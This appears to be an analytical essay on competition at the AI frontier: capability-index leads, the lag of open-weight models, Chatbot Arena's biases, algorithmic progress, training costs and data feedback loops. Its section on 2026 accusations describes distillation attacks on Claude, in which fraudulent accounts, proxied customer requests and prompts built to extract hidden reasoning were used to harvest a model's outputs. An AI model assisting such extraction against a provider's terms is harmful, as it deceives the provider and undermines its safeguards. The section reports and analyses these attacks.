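Many of these changes in the lead were statistical ties. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the margin of error on each score was several points. Epoch counts a model as the new leader if its central estimate is higher by any amount, so some leads would last longer if Epoch required a statistically significant difference.

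In June 2026, it was unclear even whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead. The news site ProPakistani reported Epoch AI's announcement that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In the data behind Epoch's July analysis of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again by 0.8. Neither model had changed, but Epoch re-estimates the whole scale whenever it adds benchmarks or models, which moves old scores slightly. This is probably also why GPT-6 Astra had 169 points in November but only 166 in Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

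Safety filters can matter as much as these revisions. Fable 5 declined some requests that its filters flagged, and testers could either count a refusal as a failure or pass the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw requests passed to the older model on about 8% of tasks. When two models are a point apart, how testers handle refusals could decide which one leads.

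Which model leads also depends on the subject. Lee found GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and at a record 170 in mathematics, but three points behind it in software engineering. A company that wanted a model to write code had little reason to switch to the new leader. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but also found it weak at software engineering.

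Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have ever led the index, and by mid-August 2026 Google had fallen well behind the other two. Its best model at the time, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157, a level OpenAI had passed five months earlier. Grok 4.6 from SpaceXAI and Muse Spark 1.2 from Meta were about six months behind. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than all three, though by less than the margin of error. A large budget and secret weights are evidently not enough to keep a developer at the front. Comparisons of "open" and "closed" models mostly compare open models with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

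### How far behind open-weight models are

For its latest estimate, Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates.

Epoch uses a bootstrap to decide what counts as significantly better. Many times over, it draws a new random sample from its benchmark results, with some results appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every model's score. If the open model beats the older leader in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treats it as having caught up.

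On May 1, for example, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.0 on the September scores. It was above GPT-5 Pro (150.3), which had led until Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) replaced it on November 18. If an open model has to score strictly higher to catch up, the lag was 5.4 months. But if Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the samples, it had also caught up with that model, which led until December 11, and the lag falls to 4.6 months. If it also did this against the next leader, GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1), the lag would be 2.8 months.

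Epoch's average lag for the five months was four months, or six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points is almost seven months of progress, which is much closer to the six-month figure. The 5% rule may also make it easier for a model with few test results to count as caught up, because its score is more uncertain. For a buyer who wants to know when an open model will probably be as good as today's leader, six months is the better estimate. It is also the delay that Goldstein and Salib assumed.

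An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, used a different method. Epoch took each score that the leaders had reached and measured how long open models took to match it, again counting statistical ties as having caught up. It found an average lag of 3.5 months, which it rounded to three, and a difference of about 7 points. The lag varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leader, about a month after Claude's release. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the methods differ and the 90% interval for the older figure ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

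### Public tests and private tests

The lag can also be measured on individual benchmarks, as the time between the first closed model and the first open model passing a given score threshold, such as 40%. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 threshold crossings, the lag in mid-2026 was 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions.

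The most likely reason for the difference is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. They may leave test questions in their training data or train on very similar tasks. Epoch AI gives this as a reason its own estimate may be too low.

But several things could exaggerate the difference. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse than the developer's own. Closed developers have also had partial access to the questions in a few of the private tests, which could have helped their models pass the marks early. And the three benchmarks of abstract reasoning, where the lag was widest, were all private, so part of the difference may come from the subject rather than from privacy.

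This method measures how long recently closed leads lasted before open models caught up. It leaves out any score that no open model has reached yet, so it cannot show how long today's leads will last.

### One model, five different lags

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the same tests should not be used for all years. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks), use different benchmarks for each, and measure how long open models took to beat the era's first important closed model. By their account, this time has halved with each era, falling to 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agentic era, when Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5.

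Three eras are very few data points for a trend, and the result depends on which model starts each era. Opus 4.5 was chosen because most experts saw it as the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass its score. The result also depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that DeepSeek did not match o1-preview until May 2025, whereas on the ECI its R1 model was already ahead in January.

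Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines fewer tests than the ECI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking skills.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched or passed | Lag |
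|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| Agentic tasks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| ECI, strictly higher score (Epoch AI) | GPT-5 Pro | 7 months |

GPT-5.4 scores more than four points higher than GLM-5.2 on the ECI, although the two are level on the Artificial Analysis index. Both indices are averages, but they emphasize different skills. Artificial Analysis has also since changed its index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations and emphasizes office work, coding and science.

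Sources disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. yaroslavvb found that it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and then shrank to between two and three and a half months. In the count over 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since. V3 and R1 came out less than four weeks apart, so the choice of which one to start from can easily reverse the trend. The evidence supports a lag of roughly four to eight months in 2026, but not a confident claim that it is growing or shrinking.

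All these figures measure the time between public releases. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, so followers can be further behind a leader's unreleased models than leaderboards show.

### A short lag with a large gap

A model's lag in months can shrink while its gap in capability grows. If the leaders improve quickly, an open model only four months behind can still be much weaker than the best model on sale, for example in cybersecurity.

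AISI found that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks on company networks, one of which requires a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The lag was longer for the simulated attacks than for the short tasks. That fits the argument that small differences in reliability add up over many steps, although AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also warned that it couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or planning ability.

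CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the American government, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Both findings can be right because AISI had measured some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 matched models from February, before those jumps, so its four-month lag meant a large gap in skill.

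Open models had not caught up with those jumps by the autumn. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity. In September, it had found a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about furniture assembly from photographs of half-built IKEA pieces. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. At that pace, a seven-month lag can separate a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds.

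### What went wrong with Chatbot Arena

Before these indices became common, people often judged the race by Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra cited. Its visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that the leaderboard's rules favoured a few large companies.

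The main problem was private testing, which let some developers enter many versions of a model under false names and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means a 53% chance of winning a comparison instead of 50%. OpenAI's lead over Google in late 2024 was less than twice that size. The top-ranked version also did not have to be the one that customers could buy.

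Large developers also received far more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. On some days, up to 34% of comparisons involved a model from one of those two companies, ten times the maximum for a nonprofit developer such as Allen AI. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer could therefore rise in the rankings by learning what Arena visitors like, without making its model better at anything else.

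The organisers had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Most of the quietly retired models were open. The ranking method relies on comparing models through shared opponents, so it works less well when many of those opponents disappear.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and a commercial interest in the result. They disclosed this. The study began when they noticed that Cohere's open model was appearing less often than closed ones. They complained in November 2024, and in December the organisers published a policy promising to show models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues still found large differences in 2025. They asked the organisers to publish every score, limit private versions to perhaps three at a time, and retire open and closed models equally.

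Since then, the tests people use to follow the frontier have changed more clearly than the Arena has. The 2026 estimates of lag all use set tasks rather than visitors' votes, and many of the newer tasks involve hours of programming or research, which a visitor can't judge by reading two short answers. Cloutier and colleagues point out that set tasks also have a weakness, because developers can build reinforcement learning environments that closely resemble a public benchmark.

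### When a small gap is worth a lot of money

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the work customers pay for. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement, while GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 21%. Fable 5.2 was five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the ECI and completed about twice as many projects to that standard.

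Small differences in reliability may add up here too, because a client usually rejects a project with one serious fault. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and the client accepts it only if all are met. A model that meets each requirement 95.7% of the time would have about 41% of its projects accepted, compared with about 21% for a model that meets each requirement 92.5% of the time. The two models would score only three percentage points apart on a test that gave credit for each requirement.

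Epoch gives partial credit when it tests models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked models to do jobs such as graphic design and planning research. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of the criteria on average. When Hong tested six models in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

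The gap in commercial value can be larger still. A company might have 100 projects that are each worth $1,000 if they succeed, and spend $100 checking each result. Before the price of using the model, one that succeeds 41 times is worth $31,000 and one that succeeds 21 times is worth $11,000. The better model succeeds about twice as often but is worth almost three times as much. On easy projects, where the two might succeed 99 and 98 times, they would be worth $89,000 and $88,000, and the company could choose the cheaper one. Mowshowitz (2026) judged similarly in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the new model was not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but was worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks.

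Revenue has not closely followed the rankings either. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI led the ECI for ten of the 13 weeks, but Anthropic's revenue was well above OpenAI's. Cloutier and colleagues think Anthropic gained from the tools it built around its models, especially Claude Code, which lets Claude read, change and run a programmer's files. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on their tests but was not better to use, because OpenAI's equivalent tool was still crude. In August 2026 they wrote that Kimi K3 might outscore Fable 5 on their tests, but that they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

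## How followers catch up and how leaders try to prevent it

A follower can match a leader's earlier model cheaply because methods improve, other developers publish their work, and people who know unpublished methods change jobs. It can also train its model on answers from the leader's model. Researchers have repeatedly estimated how fast methods improve, but they have hardly measured the other three factors.

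### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Goldstein and Salib's figure, a halving every eight months, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Its researchers took 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each predicted Wikipedia articles or an older collection of news text. They then fitted a curve in which the loss depends on a model's size, its training data and the year:

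L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and Y the year. The rates a and b capture what a model gains just from being built later, as if it were bigger and had read more. If better methods doubled the effective size every 16 months and the effective data every 16 months, effective computing power, which is roughly their product, would double every eight. The central estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14. At the rounded figure of eight months, the saving is about 2.8-fold a year, but the interval allows anything from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. It covers only pre-training.

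A later estimate is about twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the same kind of combined capability score as the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is the computing used in training, k is how much extra computing helps, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differed in size but not in recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But Llama 2 alone gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no saving at all to fiftyfold.

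In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested what a developer could gain from public knowledge alone. They trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed 12-fold, and better recipes 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

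| Estimate | What it covers | Saving per year | Cost after a year of matching a $5 billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | $2.7 billion |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | $1.8 billion |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability of leading models, to 2025 | 6-fold | $0.8 billion |

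Scale probably explains part of the spread. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. For runs of 10^16 operations, tiny by current standards, the total gain from new methods could be as low as 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips. A start-up with a small budget may therefore benefit less from new methods than a follower that spends almost as much as the leaders.

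The same paper found that progress came in a few large jumps. At 2023 levels of computing power, the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer accounted for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Google and its sister company DeepMind published both ideas, so followers could use them without having to discover them. Later improvements may spread more slowly, because the leading developers now publish much less.

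### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's internal data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers use pre-training loss to set limits on their own progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

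Kaplan credited better algorithms, which he said had become the main source of growth in capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found that extra computing contributed more from 2012 to 2023. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one run, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, explains. He still called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

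The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but a commenter there notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded it.

Kaplan's data also show how much a developer can gain after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A follower with a decent base model may therefore be able to improve it a great deal without paying for another large pre-training run.

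### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that training the model cost $5.576 million, the best-known figure in the argument about cheap followers. The estimate covers 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and finished pre-training in less than two months.

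Much of the saving came from engineering. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time, and wrote software that let the chips calculate while they exchanged data.

The figure excludes salaries as well as earlier research and experiments. Two of the main design ideas came from DeepSeek-V2, so V3's budget did not include the cost of developing them. Post-training appears to have cost only $10,000, but in that stage DeepSeek used one of its R1 models to teach V3 to reason, and it had to develop that model separately. Buying the chips would also have cost far more than renting them for two months. At $40,000 each with servers and cables, the price in the earlier example, 2,048 chips would cost about $82 million.

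*The End of the Foundation Model Era* gives the figure as the cost of R1, a different model, and treats it as a refutation of the idea that frontier AI is expensive. The figure can't refute that, because it leaves out whatever DeepSeek spent on working out how to build the model, but it is a believable price for the final training run. If the cost of matching a given model falls sixfold a year, matching GPT-4, which cost roughly $100 million, would have cost about $4 million when V3 came out 21 months later. The older estimate implies $16 million.

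The costs missing from DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million matter much less for the next developer. Suppose DeepSeek had spent $150 million on staff and experiments before the final training run. Its true cost would be about $156 million, 28 times the published figure. A developer that read DeepSeek's report might spend $20 million getting similar software to work and then $5.6 million on the run. Its total would be under $26 million, less than five times the published figure. A company that downloaded V3 and adapted it for $1 million would spend less than the published figure.

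V3's training cost also provides a rough estimate for larger runs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3's 14.8 trillion tokens. A run of 10^26 operations is 30 times as large and would cost about $160 million at the same price per operation. Reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently, so a real run might cost several times that. Even that would be far less than the roughly $6.5 billion Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026. A leader probably spends most of its money working out what to do in the final run, and it loses the advantage of knowing this when the recipe gets out.

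### Building on other people's models

The second imitator in the example had little reason to train its own copy of V3, since the original was free. It would have done better to start from V3's weights or improve on V3's design. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has an architecture very close to V3's.

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* estimates that a frontier training run cost about $1.5 billion in 2026, some 40 times as much as refining an open model to match the previous frontier's capability. In its scenarios for 2030, the frontier run costs $18 billion to $38 billion and the refinement only about $5 million. These projections assume that someone keeps releasing better open models to refine.

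Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks that Chinese developers benefit especially, because they openly build on one another's innovations. He builds open models and is a prominent advocate of them, but he expected them to stay six to nine months behind. He was surprised that they had kept so close, given how much more the American leaders spend on research computing and data.

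Published weights and papers leave out some of what a follower needs. DeepSeek did not publish V3's training text, and better data was the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's experiment. They suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. If so, keeping data secret protects leaders less than the experiment suggests.

### People who change employer

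Employees who leave a leading developer take some of its unpublished knowledge with them. California, where most American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and by 2026 it had more revenue than OpenAI. In 2023 researchers from Meta and DeepMind founded Mistral, which released its open-weight Mixtral model that December.

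People can also pass on methods without changing jobs. Lambert says it is accepted in Silicon Valley for researchers to discuss their models' latest technical secrets with friends at other companies. This is an insider's impression, and such conversations are hard to count, but it is consistent with several well-funded firms reaching similar results within months.

Hiring rivals' engineers is not enough to catch up. Meta reportedly offered engineers $100 million, but its Muse Spark 1.2 was still about six months behind the leader in August 2026. A new employee may know which method worked at their old company but lack the data, software or colleagues that made it work. No one seems to have measured how many months a typical hire saves.

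### Training on the leader's answers

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns to copy the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Paris" 70% and "Lyon" 20%, the student learns both numbers. Companies that sell closed models usually return only text, so an outsider has to use a cruder method, which is to send the teacher many prompts, discard the bad answers, and train the student to produce the good ones.

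Distilling a closed model is cheap. Suppose a follower collects 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each. Those 32 billion tokens would cost $800,000 at $25 per million, the output price of Claude Opus 4.8. They would also equal only 0.2% of the text used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, so distillation can't replace pre-training. But it can give the follower the results of post-training research that cost the leader far more.

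A student can pick up habits well this way, such as how to lay out a solution, check it and decide when to use a tool. DeepSeek reported that V3's reasoning improved notably after it learned R1's habits of checking and reflecting. The student does not learn facts and skills that never come up in the teacher's answers. Long tasks are also difficult, because the student makes mistakes the teacher would have avoided and has no example of how to recover from them. Reinforcement learning helps by letting a model practise and learn from its own mistakes, and Lambert argued in February 2026 that distillation was becoming less important for this reason. A follower that relies on reinforcement learning can still use a closed model to write the tasks or grade the attempts.

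### The accusations of 2026

That same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026).

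By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distillation attacks on Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, mentions 151 million exchanges in a single Alibaba operation. It also describes less direct methods. Some developers allegedly passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and some allegedly bought records of other people's conversations from resellers.

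American agencies also accused six Chinese companies of distillation in a September 8 advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

The replies mostly questioned the Americans' motives. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment by publication. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*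 (Martindale, 2026) reported that China's government warned in September of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that developers legitimately distil their own models. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. For competition, how much the student models improved matters more, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure that. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures also don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. A better test would be to train the same base model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results.

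### How well the leaders' defences work

**Closed weights** have the clearest effect. When Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, outsiders had modified versions running on laptops within weeks. In 2026, open-weight developers needed roughly four to eight months to match a closed model, and they had to train their own models to do it. Closed weights therefore delay followers by some months and force them to spend money on training, but they don't stop anyone with enough money and skill.

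**Keeping methods unpublished** also seems to delay followers by months. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one developer makes an advance, and the others work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. The best example is OpenAI's o1, whose training method OpenAI kept secret. DeepSeek still matched o1-preview after about four to eight and a half months, depending on the tests.

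**Hidden reasoning** was part of the same case, so its separate effect is hard to judge. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The full reasoning would have been ideal material for distillation. According to ClawBeat, the large Alibaba operation used prompts designed to extract the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Followers evidently value the reasoning enough to try to obtain it even when it is hidden.

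**Terms of use and restricted access** look weak. Anthropic says the developers it accused in February broke its terms and its ban on use from certain regions. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so each might have looked like an ordinary customer's. When Anthropic closes an account, the follower keeps the answers it already has. Martindale thinks direct attacks are fairly simple to stop but purchased conversations will remain a problem. The reported volumes grew from February to September, which does not suggest that the blocks were working, although Anthropic may just have become better at detecting the traffic.

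**Limited release** should work better against distillation, because a follower can't query a model it can't access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. By October, open models had not matched that spring's jump in hacking skill. But the jump was unusually large, so they might have been just as far behind even if anyone could have bought access. In its June letter about Alibaba, which Chen and Zhang describe, Anthropic argued that distillation would help China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities, which suggests it did not think limited release alone was enough.

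This defence is also the most expensive. A developer that holds a model back for four months gives up four months of general sales, and a rival may release an equally good model in the meantime. Holding a model back makes more sense if the developer can use it for its own research.

### Who gains from publishing weights

A mid-ranked developer loses little by publishing its model. If buyers can already get an equally good open model for little more than the cost of running it, nobody will pay extra for a closed one. Publishing can also attract outside programmers and cloud customers. A developer that has pulled ahead would be giving away a model that customers would pay for.

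This suggests that followers will close their models as they improve, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Alibaba has done so selectively. It released the weights of many Qwen models but not those of Qwen3-Max, its flagship of September 2025. Others have not closed their models so far. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, among the strongest Chinese models of 2026, both have open weights.

Developers may find it harder to afford to publish their models. By August 2026 Fireworks, a company that hosts other developers' models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The developers who trained those models have no automatic claim on Fireworks's revenue. Lambert says only the most successful open models find many users, and he expects many small and mid-sized developers to move into a niche or change their business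 plans. If the strongest developers stopped publishing their models, the second imitator would lose its free starting point, and catching up would become expensive again.

Government policy could have a similar effect. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The news site AsiaOne reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers' access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The newsletter ChinaTalk adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

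Foreign companies could therefore keep using the Chinese weights they have already downloaded, but their access to the next generation is less certain. If officials required an export licence to release a new open-weight model, developers might delay the release or keep the model closed, and followers outside China would have to build on older models.

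## Whether users' data makes models better

A follower can copy a leader's methods, hire its engineers and train on its model's answers, but it does not get the leader's customers. If usage data from those customers improves the next model, the leader has an advantage that grows with its sales. Narechania and Sitaraman expected this data feedback loop to help a few firms widen their lead over the rest, but Goldstein and Salib think user data has become almost irrelevant.

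The loop has four links: people use the model and leave records, the developer trains on the records, the training improves the model, and the better model attracts more people. One weak link weakens the whole loop. Suppose a developer gains 10% more users and therefore 10% more conversations. If conversations make up 40% of the data for that stage of training, the data grows by 4%. If this makes the product 0.4% better, and that attracts 0.8% more users, the next round adds less than 0.1%. The gains keep shrinking, and the developer ends up with 10.9% more users in all. The total would grow without limit only if each round's gain were at least as large as the one before.

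### When a data lead stops mattering

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two firms that compete for the same customers. Each product has a basic value plus an extra value that grows as the firm learns from past customers. Learning across users improves the product for everyone, as when data from each Google Maps driver improves the traffic forecast for the others. Learning within one user improves it only for that person, as when a smart thermostat learns what temperature its owner prefers. The owner loses that benefit by changing brands, but the thermostat is no more useful to a new buyer.

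How much an across-user lead is worth depends on the shape of the learning curve. Suppose that learning from n million conversations makes a chatbot worth an extra

10 × n / (n + 1)

dollars a year to each customer. The first million conversations add $5, and all later ones together can never add more than another $5. In each row below, the leader has ten times as much data as the follower.

| Leader's conversations | Follower's conversations | Leader's advantage per customer per year |
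|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | $4.09 |
| 10 million | 1 million | $4.09 |
| 100 million | 10 million | $0.81 |
| 1 billion | 100 million | $0.09 |

A data lead stops mattering once the follower has plenty of data, even if the leader still has far more.

Rare problems are the main exception. If one conversation in 100,000 concerns an obscure tax rule, the leader in the last row has 10,000 examples and the follower has 1,000. If 1,000 examples give half of the possible value, the leader gets 91% of that value and the follower gets 50%. In *Is knowledge power?*, a plainer account of their theory, Hagiu and Wright point out that rare cases matter little for film recommendations but a great deal for self-driving cars, where most of the commercial value may come from the last fraction of a percent of accuracy.

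A firm with no data can also win if it learns fast enough. Suppose the leader's data is worth $10 a year to each customer, an entrant needs T years of sales to learn as much, and both firms value a dollar next year at 90 cents. If all the entrant's learning pays off at the end of the T years, the formula in the 2020 paper implies that the entrant wins if its product is otherwise better by at least

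10 × (1 − 0.9^T)

dollars a year. If it can catch up in one year, it needs a product only $1 better. If it needs ten years, the product has to be $6.51 better. The entrant sells at a loss while it learns, so it needs patient investors, which the leading AI developers have had. The model also assumes that staying in business costs nothing, which is far from true at the frontier.

### What search engines gain from more clicks

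Search engines are the usual comparison, because they have learned from users for decades. When people skip the first result and click the third, that suggests the third was better. In August 2024, a federal court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. It also found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals together, and that 13 months of Google's user data equalled more than 17 years of Bing's. In an analysis of 3.7 million distinct queries, 93% had appeared only on Google and less than 5% only on Bing. Most of these were rare queries, for which extra data helps most.

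In its September 2025 remedies decision, the court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but banned exclusive contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). It also ordered Google to share data with "qualified competitors" at marginal cost. Hughes Hubbard's *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v Google search case* explains that the shared data includes parts of Google's search index and of its records of how users interact with results, but not its advertising data. The remedies last six years, according to FGS Global's *Antitrust alert judge's remedies decision in Google Search*.

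The court's numbers measure how much more data Google had, but not how much the data improved its results or how many customers it gained from the improvement. Economists have tried to measure both. Hagiu and Wright cite 2018 work by Schaefer and colleagues, who found that search results improve with more data on earlier searches, and that data about the individual searcher is particularly valuable.

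*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on why so many American desktop users choose Google. The researchers asked some users to actively choose a search engine, paid some Google users to try Bing, and changed the default to Bing for others. They also used Microsoft's search logs to estimate how more data would affect Bing's results. In their model of how people choose, correcting people's beliefs and removing the obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points. Giving Microsoft Google's click and query data might have only a limited effect on market shares.

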